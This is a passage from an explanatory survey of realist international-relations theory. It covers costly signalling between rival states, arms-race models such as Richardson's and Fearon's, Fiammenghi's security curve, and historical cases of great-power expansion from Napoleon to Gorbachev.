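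The 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles follows the same reasoning. Even missile defenses for cities can endanger other states, because a state whose cities were safe could threaten others without fearing retaliation. By limiting these defenses, each superpower gave up a chance to escape destruction but became more confident that its own missiles would deter the other. Neither had to trust the other's good will, as long as it could detect a violation in time to respond. Two states can reduce the risk further by cooperating in small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. Some forms of restraint may also reveal a rival's aims, if an aggressor would have to give up too much to imitate them.

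Mearsheimer's review of Glaser's later book, *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), objects that the theory is normative and not explanatory, an objection similar to the one he makes to Waltz's theory. This seriously limits the theory's use for predicting a government's behavior, but it matters less to whether a state could safely stop seeking power.

### Why states expand too far

Defensive realists think restraint is often wise, so they have to explain why great powers have so often lacked it. Glaser names Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) and Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999), along with his own article, as the main statements of defensive realism. (Jack Snyder is a different scholar from Glenn Snyder.) Jack Snyder and Van Evera both look for much of the explanation inside states.

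Jack Snyder asks why states expand past the point where they provoke overwhelming opposition. His answer, as Legro and Moravcsik (1999) summarize it in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, is that small groups profit from expansion at everyone else's expense. If, for example, a colony earned 1,000 investors $20 million a year and cost 10 million taxpayers $50 million, the country would lose $30 million. But each investor would gain $20,000 and each taxpayer would lose only $5, so the investors would lobby much harder.

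The damage grows when several such groups trade support. When the army and navy back each other's favorite projects, the state makes more enemies than either group would have chosen. To win over the public, the groups also spread the idea that expansion brings security, and some leaders come to believe it. Jack Snyder thinks the timing of a country's industrialization affects how much power such groups have.

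Van Evera puts more weight on mistaken beliefs about power, especially the belief that conquest is easy. He traces these errors to manipulation by elites, self-serving bureaucracies, militarism and nationalist ideology. Armed services, for example, may exaggerate the advantages of attack because offensive plans justify larger budgets. If leaders believe these claims, a state in a fairly safe world may act as if it were in Jervis's worst world.

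States can also overexpand without lobbying. A state that takes territory to protect what it already held may then want more territory to protect what it took. Balfour complained that whenever he discussed the defense of India, he found "a new sphere which we have got to guard", and that the gateways to India kept moving farther from India.

### Would states that want only security compete?

Mearsheimer conflates two kinds of competition, conquest and arming, when he objects that rational states would hardly compete if expansion defeated itself. A state with nothing to gain from conquest may still have a good reason to arm, because doing nothing is also dangerous. Glenn Snyder points out that discussions of the security dilemma often omit the option of doing nothing, though a rival may exploit a state that fails to defend itself.

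Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how this works. Its author compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railroads toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, each would have spent a good deal of money and be no safer. The author concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the option of neither side building, which is the kind Glaser wants governments to take seriously.

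Schweller objects instead that Waltz's theory has a bias toward the status quo, since it describes states that want to keep what they have and says little about states that want more. If every state wanted only to survive, Schweller asks, "why would they feel threatened?" In his view, predatory states drive the whole process.

Glenn Snyder expects Waltz would reply that his theory allows for predatory states but does not need to explain them. States cannot be sure that no predatory state exists or will arise, so they can compete even if all of them want only security. This reply answers Schweller's question about fear, but his complaint about the theory's scope stands because the reply does not explain what predatory states will do.

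Predatory states also affect how much power is enough. A state has to be safe against the most dangerous neighbor it is likely to face, and it may not recognize how dangerous that neighbor is. Jervis thinks the British were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany in the 1930s that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### Is it still realism?

Legro and Moravcsik object that many defensive realists have abandoned realism. They argue that a distinctive realist theory needs three assumptions: that states are rational, unitary actors in anarchy, that their basic goals are fixed and in conflict, and that material resources decide who prevails. Theories that explain expansion by domestic interest groups or false beliefs, they argue, belong to other schools of thought. They regard Jack Snyder's theory as classically liberal, meaning that it explains foreign policy by the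 interests that prevail within a society. Fareed Zakaria similarly complains that many defensive realists end up "using domestic politics to do all the work in their theories".

Jack Snyder maintains that his argument is fully consistent with defensive realism. He argues that other states usually punish excessive expansion, and that domestic politics leads some states to expand anyway. In his defense, the first claim is about relations among states, and a realist can hold it while borrowing from another theory to explain the exceptions. But if the exceptions include most of the great powers that mattered, the borrowed theory explains more than realism does.

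The objection is much weaker against Jervis. Legro and Moravcsik accept theories of the offense-defense balance as realist, and say their definition allows most theories in which states prefer security. They would object only where a theory explains what states do by false beliefs about the balance rather than by the balance itself. Jervis's account of 1914 relies on such beliefs, but his reasons for thinking that two states can be safe at once do not.

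If Jack Snyder and Van Evera's domestic explanation is right, a state can have all the power it needs and still seek more, because the people who benefit from expansion have enough influence to continue it or have persuaded their leaders that the country is in danger.

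## Can a state learn that its rival wants only security?

A state that keeps arming because its generals lobby well looks, from abroad, much like one preparing to attack. If two states that want only security could recognize each other, both could stop at a moderate level of arms. Otherwise, each must allow for the chance that the other is greedy, meaning it would take advantage of a rival even if it were already safe. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) traces much of the dispute between offensive realists and their critics to whether such recognition is possible. Offensive realists think the uncertainty is permanent and that states must assume the worst, while the critics think a state that wants only security can often show this.

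### Signals that a greedy state would not send

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that a state can learn that its rival wants only security by watching for actions that a greedy state would be unwilling to take. A promise of peace is weak evidence, because a greedy state gives up nothing by making one. Scrapping the divisions needed for an invasion is stronger evidence, because a greedy state would have to give up the conquests it wanted, while a state that wants only security would lose just some protection.

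A costly signal is a concession that a greedy state would lose too much by faking. For example, a state might cut its forces, pass up an easy chance to expand, or buy mainly defensive weapons. Kydd also thought that leaders could send such a signal by publicly committing to a peaceful ideology that their voters would punish them for abandoning.

A security-seeking state and a greedy state both risk being exploited when they cooperate, but only the greedy state also gives up a chance to exploit its rival. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A state may not always need to make a concession, however. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, present a model in which a state can reassure others just by keeping up a cooperative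 public position, because a hostile state loses something by hiding its policy behind one.

### How large should the concession be?

In Kydd's model, two states meet twice, and each time they choose whether to cooperate (by cutting arms, for example) or refuse. Yoder and Haynes illustrate it with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Contented state | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
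| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Each state's trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to the other being contented. If the states met only once, a contented state should cooperate only if *t* is at least one half. If *t* were one third, two contented states would not cooperate and would get nothing, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation.

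An earlier meeting over something less important may help. The payoffs in this first meeting are multiplied by *s*, its stakes relative to those of the second. Suppose contented states cooperate in the first meeting and greedy ones refuse, and contented states cooperate again only if both did so the first time. This pattern can last only if neither kind of state would do better by breaking it.

Take *s* = 1 and *t* = 1/3. A greedy state that fakes cooperation gets 1 now and 2 later if its rival is contented, and −1 if its rival is greedy, for an average of 1/3. If it refuses, it gets 2 from a contented rival now and nothing later, for an average of 2/3, so it refuses. A contented state averages 2/3 by cooperating and 1/3 by refusing, so it cooperates, and the signal separates the two types. The same calculation for smaller and larger stakes gives different results:

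| Stakes of first meeting (*s*) | Contented state: cooperate / refuse | Greedy state: cooperate / refuse | Who cooperates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.60 / 0.13 | Both, so the signal fails |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 | Only the contented state |
| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 | Neither |

A greedy state cooperates when the stakes are low so that it can cheat later, when there is more to win. Even a state that wants only security is afraid to cooperate first when the stakes are high.

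Kydd concludes that contented states can find a suitable signal "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". With these payoffs, and *t* below one half, the signal works when *s* is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). This range always exists but becomes very narrow as trust falls. If *t* is one third, *s* can be anywhere from about 0.67 to 2. If *t* is one tenth, *s* must be between 0.2 and 0.25, and no government can measure the importance of an arms cut that finely. Offensive realists call this the "Goldilocks problem".

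Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As Kydd predicted, a cooperative first move was better evidence that a player was contented when the stakes were higher. Contented players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of contented players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stakes were intermediate.

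But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. When trust began at one third, pairs of contented players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states but may describe how people behave. Students playing for a dollar are a weak guide to what a cabinet would do, though the experimenters told them the exact odds that their partner was contented, an advantage cabinets lack.

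### Rosato's case against recognition

Sebastian Rosato argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15) that great powers can hardly ever be confident that their peers are peaceful. By intentions he means a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know these plans, and those people have reasons to keep them secret. Rosato summarized the argument in an International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

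Rosato distinguishes a state's intentions from its goals. A state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating a rival, so learning that it wants only security would not prove that its rival is safe. Goals are also hard to discover. Even historians with access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony.

He also doubts that a state's domestic character reveals its plans. He counts Germany as a liberal great power that fought four others in the First World War, though many historians would object to calling the Kaiser's Germany liberal. He adds that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. But that doesn't refute the narrower claim that democracies seldom fight each other, which is the claim that matters when two democracies judge each other's intentions.

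Large arms cuts could signal peaceful intentions, but Rosato argues that great powers seldom make them because they would be left vulnerable and might look weak. Great powers also cannot easily signal peaceful intentions by buying defensive weapons. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive, and a great power has so many military tasks that it needs both offensive and defensive weapons. Aggressors have reason to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter attack.

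Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds that it is especially hard to recognize that a rival wants only security when that rival is rising. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have behaved well at that stage. Arms cuts can also be dangerous for an honest state that has other enemies. If the United States cut its army to reassure Russia, it would have fewer troops to use against anyone else. Yoder thinks these problems make reassurance harder but does not conclude that it is impossible.

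### How confident does a state have to be?

In *Correspondence* (2015), Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen challenged Rosato in the journal that had published his article, and he replied in the same exchange. Haas and Owen both study how ideology affects relations between states. Glaser and Kydd have argued in their books that a rational government should adjust its estimate of a rival even when new evidence is inconclusive, and act on the revised estimate.

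How sure a state needs to be about its rival depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. In the single meeting described above, a state loses 1 if it is exploited, and it should cooperate if it is at least 50 percent sure that its rival is contented. If it stood to lose 99, it would need to be 99 percent sure. Rosato's doubts are therefore much more damaging where a state could lose its independence through a mistake than where it would lose a few border posts. A state can lower the confidence it needs by making itself harder to exploit, for instance with defenses that would hold even if its rival cheated.

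Rosato gave a longer answer in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book that rejects six arguments for thinking that states can read each other's intentions. One of these is that several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-third chance that its rival is contented, and then sees four clues, each twice as likely to come from a contented state as from a greedy one. If the clues are independent, the probability rises to 89 percent. But if a single deception could produce all four, together they may be little better evidence than one. Rosato's argument is strongest for clues that a deceiver can easily fake together, such as speeches, visits and treaties with no inspections.

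### Gorbachev's concessions

The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev made several concessions that were hard to dismiss as token gestures. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, it destroyed about 1,850 missiles while the United States destroyed about 850. It began withdrawing from Afghanistan in the spring of 1988. That December, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. He promised to remove six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units that would have been especially useful in an invasion.

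Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used archives and interviews to trace how American officials judged Soviet intentions. In late 1985, President Reagan still thought that Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider in 1987, partly because Gorbachev had accepted the American proposal on missiles. Two events in the spring of 1988 convinced them that Soviet intentions had changed: the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections, an independent judiciary and freedom of speech.

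Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds some six months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, so the cuts may have confirmed their new opinion but can't have caused it. The political reforms may have been an easier signal for Gorbachev to send, since a rival can exploit the loss of a tank division more readily than an election.

Other officials drew different conclusions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until late 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". The intelligence agencies paid most attention to Soviet military strength, which they overestimated. Through 1988 they described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics to gain time for the Soviet economy and weaken support for Western rearmament. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, and in an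 estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Kydd regards the end of the Cold War as a success for costly signals. Gorbachev acted in ways that an expansionist would not have, and American leaders gradually came to believe him. Rosato argues that this is one of the cases others mistake for mutual trust, and that the superpowers still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. Both sides kept thousands of nuclear warheads, which suggests that neither was willing to rely on trust alone. But Reagan's change of mind is hard to reconcile with the idea that great powers must always assume the worst.

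Reagan's conclusion is reassuring, but his method is less so. Yarhi-Milo finds that he relied heavily on his personal impressions of Gorbachev from four summit meetings. Neville Chamberlain used the same method in September 1938, when he met Hitler and got the impression of "a man who could be relied upon". Leaders who trust their own judgment of character may recognize a rival that wants only security sooner than their intelligence agencies do, but they may also mistake a greedy rival for one that wants only security.

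### When intentions change later

In Kydd's model, a state contented at the first meeting is still contented at the second. As Mearsheimer warns, real states can change in between, and Rosato considers this a greater difficulty than reading present intentions. Yoder cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that leaders can easily commit their countries to a policy far into the future.

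Even a perfect signal would not remove this problem. Suppose a contented government has a 5 percent chance each year of giving way to a greedy one. A rival that is certain of the government's good intentions today can be only 36 percent confident that they will last 20 years.

But a state may not need to look that far ahead. If it could rebuild its defenses in two years, the main danger is that the other government changes within that time, which has about a 10 percent chance of happening. Concessions that destroy weapons help here because a hostile successor would first have to replace the weapons, and others might notice. This is true whether or not the concessions were sincere.

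By the time Gorbachev lost power in December 1991, the missiles he had agreed to destroy were gone. The INF Treaty bound his successors until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that the treaty prohibited.

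## When does more power stop adding to security?

A government that cannot be sure of its rival's intentions still has to decide how many missiles to buy. Scholars have built several simple models of that decision, which show what must be true for a state to reach a point where it would stop seeking more power. A government can't use them to calculate how much power is enough, because it would have to guess the numbers.

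### The price of the next unit

Snyder treats security as something a state buys in increments. The state keeps buying as long as the next increment of power is worth more to it than anything else it could do with the money. He suggests that a defensive realist would expect diminishing returns, so the state would buy less and less and stop well short of hegemony.

Suppose a state begins with a 50 percent chance of survival, and each unit of power costs 1 and halves the remaining risk. If survival is worth *V* to the state, the *n*th unit is worth *V*/2ⁿ⁺¹.

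| Units bought | Chance of survival | Worth of the last unit if *V* = 100 | Worth of the last unit if *V* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 1.56 | 156 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 0.78 | 78 |
| 12 | 99.988% | 0.01 | 1.22 |
| 13 | 99.994% | 0.006 | 0.61 |

The state stops after 5 units if survival is worth 100, after 12 if it is worth 10,000, and after 38 even if it is worth a trillion. So the very high value on security that Snyder finds implicit in Mearsheimer's argument makes a state acquire more, but the state would be insatiable only if survival were worth infinitely more than anything else.

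Even if returns to power diminish, the stopping point may lie beyond hegemony. If 10 units were enough to make the state a hegemon, a government that valued survival at 10,000 would reach hegemony before it wanted to stop. Waltz's argument therefore works only if returns diminish fast enough for states to stop before they become hegemons.

Snyder reads Mearsheimer as denying that the returns to power diminish at all. On this reading, as a state grows stronger, each gain in power either becomes more valuable or costs less. Falling costs are easy to imagine, since Mearsheimer argues at length that conquest can pay for itself. Suppose survival is worth 100, and the first unit of power is worth 25 and costs 1. If each later unit is worth half as much as the one before and also costs half as much, the second is worth 12.5 and costs 0.5, and every unit is worth 25 times its cost. The state never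 has a reason to stop, even though each unit adds less safety than the last.

The price of power also depends on domestic politics. Jervis points out that pressing needs at home raise the opportunity cost of arms, while a military-industrial complex may lead a government to value arms for their own sake. If survival is worth 100 and a unit of power costs 4, the state stops after 3 units. If the benefits to arms makers reduce the net cost to a quarter of that, it buys 7. Two governments could therefore agree about the danger and the value of survival but still arm very differently.

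All of this assumes that no other state reacts. Jervis observes that statesmen who do not understand the security dilemma see the money spent as the only drawback of new arms, and so overestimate how much security they can attain. A rival's response is another drawback, because it may undo some of the security gained.

### Two modest goals that do not fit together

Suppose instead that each of two states wants 10 units of arms, for dangers that have nothing to do with the other, plus a fraction *k* of whatever the other has. If they have *x* and *y* units, both are satisfied only when

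*x* = 10 + *ky* and *y* = 10 + *kx*,

which gives *x* = *y* = 10/(1 − *k*).

When *k* is 0.5, each state starts with 10 units, goes to 15 when it sees the other's 10, then to 17.5, and so on toward 20. When *k* is 0.9, they settle at 100 each, and when it is 0.99, at 1,000. The two states end up equal in each case, so reacting slightly more nervously can leave both with many times as many units and the same balance. When *k* is 1, each wants 10 units more than the other has, which is the problem of the incompatible margins again. If *k* is greater than 1, the two states move away from any agreement even faster.

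Two rivals' arms levels can settle even if one state wants a large lead, as long as the other accepts being behind. If the first wants 10 units of arms plus one and a half times the second's total, and the second wants 10 units plus half the first's total, they settle at 100 and 60 units. This happens only if the product of the two multipliers, here 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, is less than 1.

A third state can upset a stable pair. Two states with a *k* of 0.6 settle at 25 units each. If a third joins and each state reacts to both of the others, each wants 10 units plus 1.2 times what a typical rival has, so they never settle.

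Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, presents his arms-race model as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*
d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states' arms grow. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and *α* and *β* how much the fatigue and expense of its own arms hold it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, and are negative for a contented state. Arms stop changing when

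*x* = (*βg* + *kh*)/(*αβ* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *αh*)/(*αβ* − *kl*).

This resting point is stable, meaning that the states return to it after a disturbance, only if fatigue outweighs reaction (*αβ* > *kl*). If *α* and *β* are 1, *g* and *h* are 10, and *l* equals *k*, the formula reduces to 10/(1 − *k*).

Fatigue can end an arms race without satisfying either state. Suppose each state wants 10 units more than the other and adds arms each year to make up the shortfall, but the expense also makes it give up a tenth of its arms each year. Both settle at 100 units. Neither has the lead it wanted, and each stopped only because it will not pay for more. If taxpayers on either side became more willing to pay, the race would resume. Richardson considered equations in which states react to the gap between their arms, but thought them inadequate because they always lead to stable arms levels,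 while real arms races do occur.

In Richardson's main model, even two contented states can get into an arms race. Suppose *k* and *l*, which measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, are 2. Suppose also that *α* and *β*, which measure how much each state's own arms restrain further buildup, are 1, and that *g* and *h*, which are positive for grievance and negative for contentment, are −10. If the two states together have more than 20 units of arms, their total keeps growing, and if they have less, it shrinks. A modest joint reduction could therefore turn a race into disarmament. Richardson suspected that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was defensiveness, or a high *k* rather than a high *g*.

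Richardson tested the model on the defense budgets of France and Russia on one side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If both sides have the same coefficients, the yearly increase in total spending should rise in a straight line with the total, and the four points he could calculate lay close to such a line. On that line, spending would have held steady at about £195 million, a sum he thought the good will between the alliances would just have offset. The race began because they were spending slightly more than that in 1909.

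Four points on a line are weak evidence, and other processes could have produced them. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending may grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Later statistical work has found only limited evidence that rivals' military spending follows stable equations of this type. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

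Smith also cites Brito and Intriligator's argument that the model fails for technologies with increasing returns, where doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Arms may then settle at any of several levels, and arms control might move two states from a high level to a low one. The leading state would also become more dominant in its chosen technology, which would give weaker rivals a reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorism.

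Both the hopeful and the alarming results depend on states reacting by a fixed rule. Richardson knew this and wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### When arms make peace less attractive

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. A state can use arms to deter its rival, take the rival's territory, or get its way in other disputes. Both states would gain from keeping arms low, but they can reduce them only to the point where one would rather attack than stay at peace, a limit Fearon calls the "war constraint."

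Arms tighten this constraint, because a state has to pay for them every year that peace lasts but could stop paying if it eliminated its only rival. Suppose a state has an income of 100 a year. If it wins a war, it needs no more arms and has the equivalent of 120 a year, after adding the new territory and subtracting the costs of the war. If it loses, it has nothing. While it spends 10 a year on arms, peace is worth 90, so an attack makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 75 percent. If it spends 40, peace is worth 60, and a chance of just over 50 percent is enough. Its rival then needs stronger defenses to deter it. Paying for those makes peace less attractive to the rival, so the first state needs stronger defenses as well.

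Fearon contrasts this feedback with the usual security dilemma, which depends on uncertainty about the other side's aims. Neither state in the example has to be mistaken about the other. Even a state that wanted no more land might attack to end its spending on arms. If conquest gained it nothing and the war cost 20 a year, victory would be worth 80 and an even chance of victory would be worth 40. The state would prefer that gamble to peace once its arms cost more than 60 a year. A perfect signal that a state was content with its territory would not remove this motive.

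In Fearon's model, a state has enough arms for its security when its rival would rather not attack, and that amount depends on what the rival wants. In a published correction to the article, Fearon writes that when one state comes to value territory more, the other's arms level "tends to increase". A state may also have reason to arm beyond what deterrence requires, since extra arms give it an advantage in other disputes. Much of the danger in the model comes from assuming that there are only two states, which allows the winner of a war to disarm. A winner with other powerful neighbors would still need its army.

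In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) extend Fearon's model to examine what happens as attacking becomes easier. They find that extra arms improve a state's chance of victory most when attackers and defenders with equal forces are equally likely to win. If attackers nearly always win, being the attacker matters more than having a somewhat larger army. If attackers nearly always lose, a state can defend itself with few arms, and more arms add little to its chance of victory.

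They also find that states are best off when defense has a great advantage, because keeping the peace then takes few arms. As attacking becomes easier, deterrence requires more arms, and eventually the states go to war. But if attacking becomes easier still, wars are shorter and less destructive, and the winner has no rival left to arm against. States are therefore worst off at intermediate levels of offensive advantage. This partly contradicts the usual view that the easier it is to attack, the worse off states are.

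But this finding concerns the states' average welfare, not their security. The loser in the model ceases to exist, so two equal states that fight a quick, decisive war each have, on average, only an even chance of survival. The average welfare would do little to reassure a government that put survival first. Bressler and colleagues urge caution because leaders have often started wars they expected to be swift but that lasted for years, as Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980. They add that states would do better to end their rivalry by federation than by conquest.

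### The security curve

Fiammenghi (2011) argues in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* that as a state's share of the power in the international system grows, its security rises, then falls, and then rises again.

A weak state gains security from almost any increase in power, because it becomes a more useful ally and a harder target. Its enemies may dislike its growth, but organizing against it is not yet worth the trouble. Once the state leads a coalition strong enough to deter an attack, its allies gain little from its further growth and have more to fear from its control over them. Some leave, and neutral states that do not want to be at its mercy join the other side. From then on, the state loses more security through these defections than it gains from its additional strength.

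If a state keeps gaining power after this has stopped adding to its security, it may become so strong that all its rivals together could not defeat it. The rivals then have to side with it, which is called bandwagoning, and its security rises again.

Fiammenghi marks two points on this curve. One is the security threshold, the peak, beyond which more power makes a state less safe. He equates it with the amount of power Waltz called "appropriate". As a first approximation, he puts it at one-third of the military capabilities in the system, because Jack Levy and William Thompson found that Europe's great powers tended to balance against a continental power that had about that much.

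At the absolute security threshold, balancing becomes impossible and more power, which had been reducing security, begins to add to it again. In principle the threshold should be 50 percent of all capabilities, since a state with more than half is stronger than all the others combined. Fiammenghi lowers it to about 45 percent because alliances are hard to form and run.

In the earlier example, a state has 40 units of power and its three neighbors have 30 each. Its share is 31 percent, just below the security threshold. When it builds up to 70 units, its share rises to 44 percent, close to the least secure point on the curve. Another 5 units would take it past 45 percent, and Fiammenghi's figures imply that it would then start to become safer. But its neighbors would still have 90 units to its 75, so this works only if they fail to combine. The government would also be risking its survival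 on a difference of a few percentage points, which is too small for anyone to measure.

Fiammenghi uses the curve to reconcile theories that seem to contradict each other. He places offensive realism on the first rising part, where a state has reason to take every opportunity to gain power, and defensive realism near the peak, where a state is better off preserving the power it has. He places unipolar realism beyond the absolute threshold. This theory holds that a great concentration of power in one state discourages aggression and keeps the system stable.

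This gives offensive realists too small a place. Waltz would agree that a weak state, on the first part of the curve, should become stronger. The two camps disagree about a state that has already reached the peak. Fiammenghi accepts that such a state can either stay where it is or try to reach the far side. A state that has gone past the peak but lacks the means to reach the far side may do best to retreat. He compares this with a firm that maximizes its profits by expanding in one market and downsizing in another. A state that wants as much security as possible can likewise choose to have less power.

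Whether the attempt is worth the risk depends on more than the shape of the curve. Fiammenghi expects balancing to fail if a state rises too fast for others to organize effective opposition, so the odds depend partly on speed.

The falling part of the curve depends on the assumption that other states will combine against a state because of its share of power. Fiammenghi also treats rivals' own arms programs as relatively ineffective, so a state that tries to increase its share can do so. In Richardson's model, by contrast, a rival may match every increase, so two states can spend more each year while their shares stay the same. A state could then be stuck at the peak even if it wanted a larger share.

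The figure of one-third is also only a rough guide. Fiammenghi grants that it may look arbitrary, and that the threshold should be higher when there are only two great powers. The figure comes from land powers in Europe. Levy and Thompson later studied sea powers and found that other states seldom balanced against the leading naval power, and were even less likely to do so as it grew stronger. Fiammenghi sets this result aside, partly because they count Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers although neither came close to hegemony. His objection is fair for those two cases, but it does not explain why larger sea powers provoked so little balancing. For a state whose strength is mainly at sea, the dip in the curve may be shallow or missing.

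## What does the history of the great powers show?

Offensive and defensive realists both appeal to history, and often to the same wars. Mearsheimer predicts that great powers will expand when they have a good chance, and that gaining power won't satisfy them. Defensive realists predict that some states will pass up such chances because they feel safe, and that states that try to dominate other great powers will usually end up worse off.

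### Mearsheimer's six cases

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer examines six great powers: Germany (1862–1945), Italy (1861–1943), Japan (1868–1945), the Soviet Union (1917–1991), Britain (1792–1945) and the United States (1800–1990). According to Snyder, Mearsheimer sets out to show that great powers "do not practice self-denial" when they could shift the balance of power in their favor, that they don't want less as they grow, and that only regional hegemons are content with what they have.

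Snyder thinks the histories of Japan, Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy strongly support offensive realism, although Gorbachev's arms cuts at the end of the Soviet case fit it poorly. These states looked for opportunities, took them, and became more aggressive as they grew stronger. Mearsheimer adds that their leaders talked and thought like offensive realists.

What the leaders said is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have been wrong about what would make them safe. *Myths of Empire*, Jack Snyder's book on overexpansion, quotes Catherine the Great as saying "that which ceases to grow begins to rot". Snyder finds that statesmen who reasoned this way exaggerated the benefits of expansion and underestimated its drawbacks.

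When one of these states held back, Mearsheimer usually concludes that its rivals had deterred it. He argues that Germany did not expand in Europe between 1871 and 1900 because expansion would have started a great-power war that it would have lost. By 1903 Germany was richer than any other European state and had a stronger army, and it soon adopted the aggressive policy known as *Weltpolitik* (world policy). But it had already passed the naval laws central to that policy in 1898 and 1900, so the timing is less clear than this suggests.

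Germany's growth fits Mearsheimer's account of how states behave, but it did not make Germany safer. Fiammenghi points out that Germany was more secure in 1887, when Bismarck's network of agreements protected it, than in 1905 or 1908, when it was much stronger. He makes the same comparison for France, which was safer in 1739 than in 1807, when Napoleon had made it the strongest power in Europe.

Mearsheimer's choice of cases also favors his theory. Snyder calls the first four "about as aggressive a collection of states as could be imagined". Mearsheimer left out Austria, France, Prussia before Bismarck and Russia before 1917 to save space, and said he was confident they would fit the theory too.

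Britain and the United States are harder tests, because both had the means to expand further than they did. Mearsheimer explains their restraint by the stopping power of water. He also expects a state behind an ocean to let a potential hegemon's neighbors contain it, and to intervene only if they cannot. This can explain both why the United States stayed out of the First World War in 1914 and why it joined in 1917. A test of the explanation would have to show whether American leaders changed course because Germany's neighbors could no longer contain it.

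### One success in six attempts

In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, an essay in The National Interest, Mearsheimer counts five great powers that seriously tried to dominate their regions and failed: Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Only the United States succeeded. Posen leaves out Japan because it was an island power, and puts the continental powers' record at "0 for 4". He thinks Mearsheimer should have tried to explain why strong land powers keep losing, and notes that the great sea powers were central to defeating them.

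Four failures are too few to show that such a bid is hopeless. If each bid had a one-in-three chance of success, all four would still fail about 20 percent of the time. The four cases are not independent, since Germany accounts for two of them and faced many of the same opponents both times. Mearsheimer thinks some of the losers came close to winning.

Modern Europe may also be unusual in how often balancing worked. Fiammenghi mentions Macedon and Rome, whose rivals could not match their resources even together, and cites research by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth on international systems outside Europe in which balancing failed. Within Europe, limited expansion sometimes worked very well. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 without facing a coalition. Austria and France each wrongly thought the other could stop Prussia alone, while Britain and Russia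 wanted a stronger Prussia to offset their own rivals.

The United States was a weak country on the Atlantic seaboard in 1783, but it came to dominate the hemisphere, and no other state prevented it. Mearsheimer argues that its leaders deliberately set out to do this. He thinks bids for hegemony can succeed because other states leave it to one another to resist and are slow to combine against the rising power. Elman (2004), in *Extending Offensive Realism*, argues instead that such bids succeed only where no strong state tries to balance against them at all.

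Elman tests this by tracing how France decided to sell Louisiana in 1803, a sale that roughly doubled the size of the United States. If France had wanted above all to keep a future great power small, it should have kept the territory or sold it to someone else. Elman finds that France sold because it was pursuing its own territorial ambitions. He concludes that continental powers will often be too busy with their own region to respond to a state rising in another.

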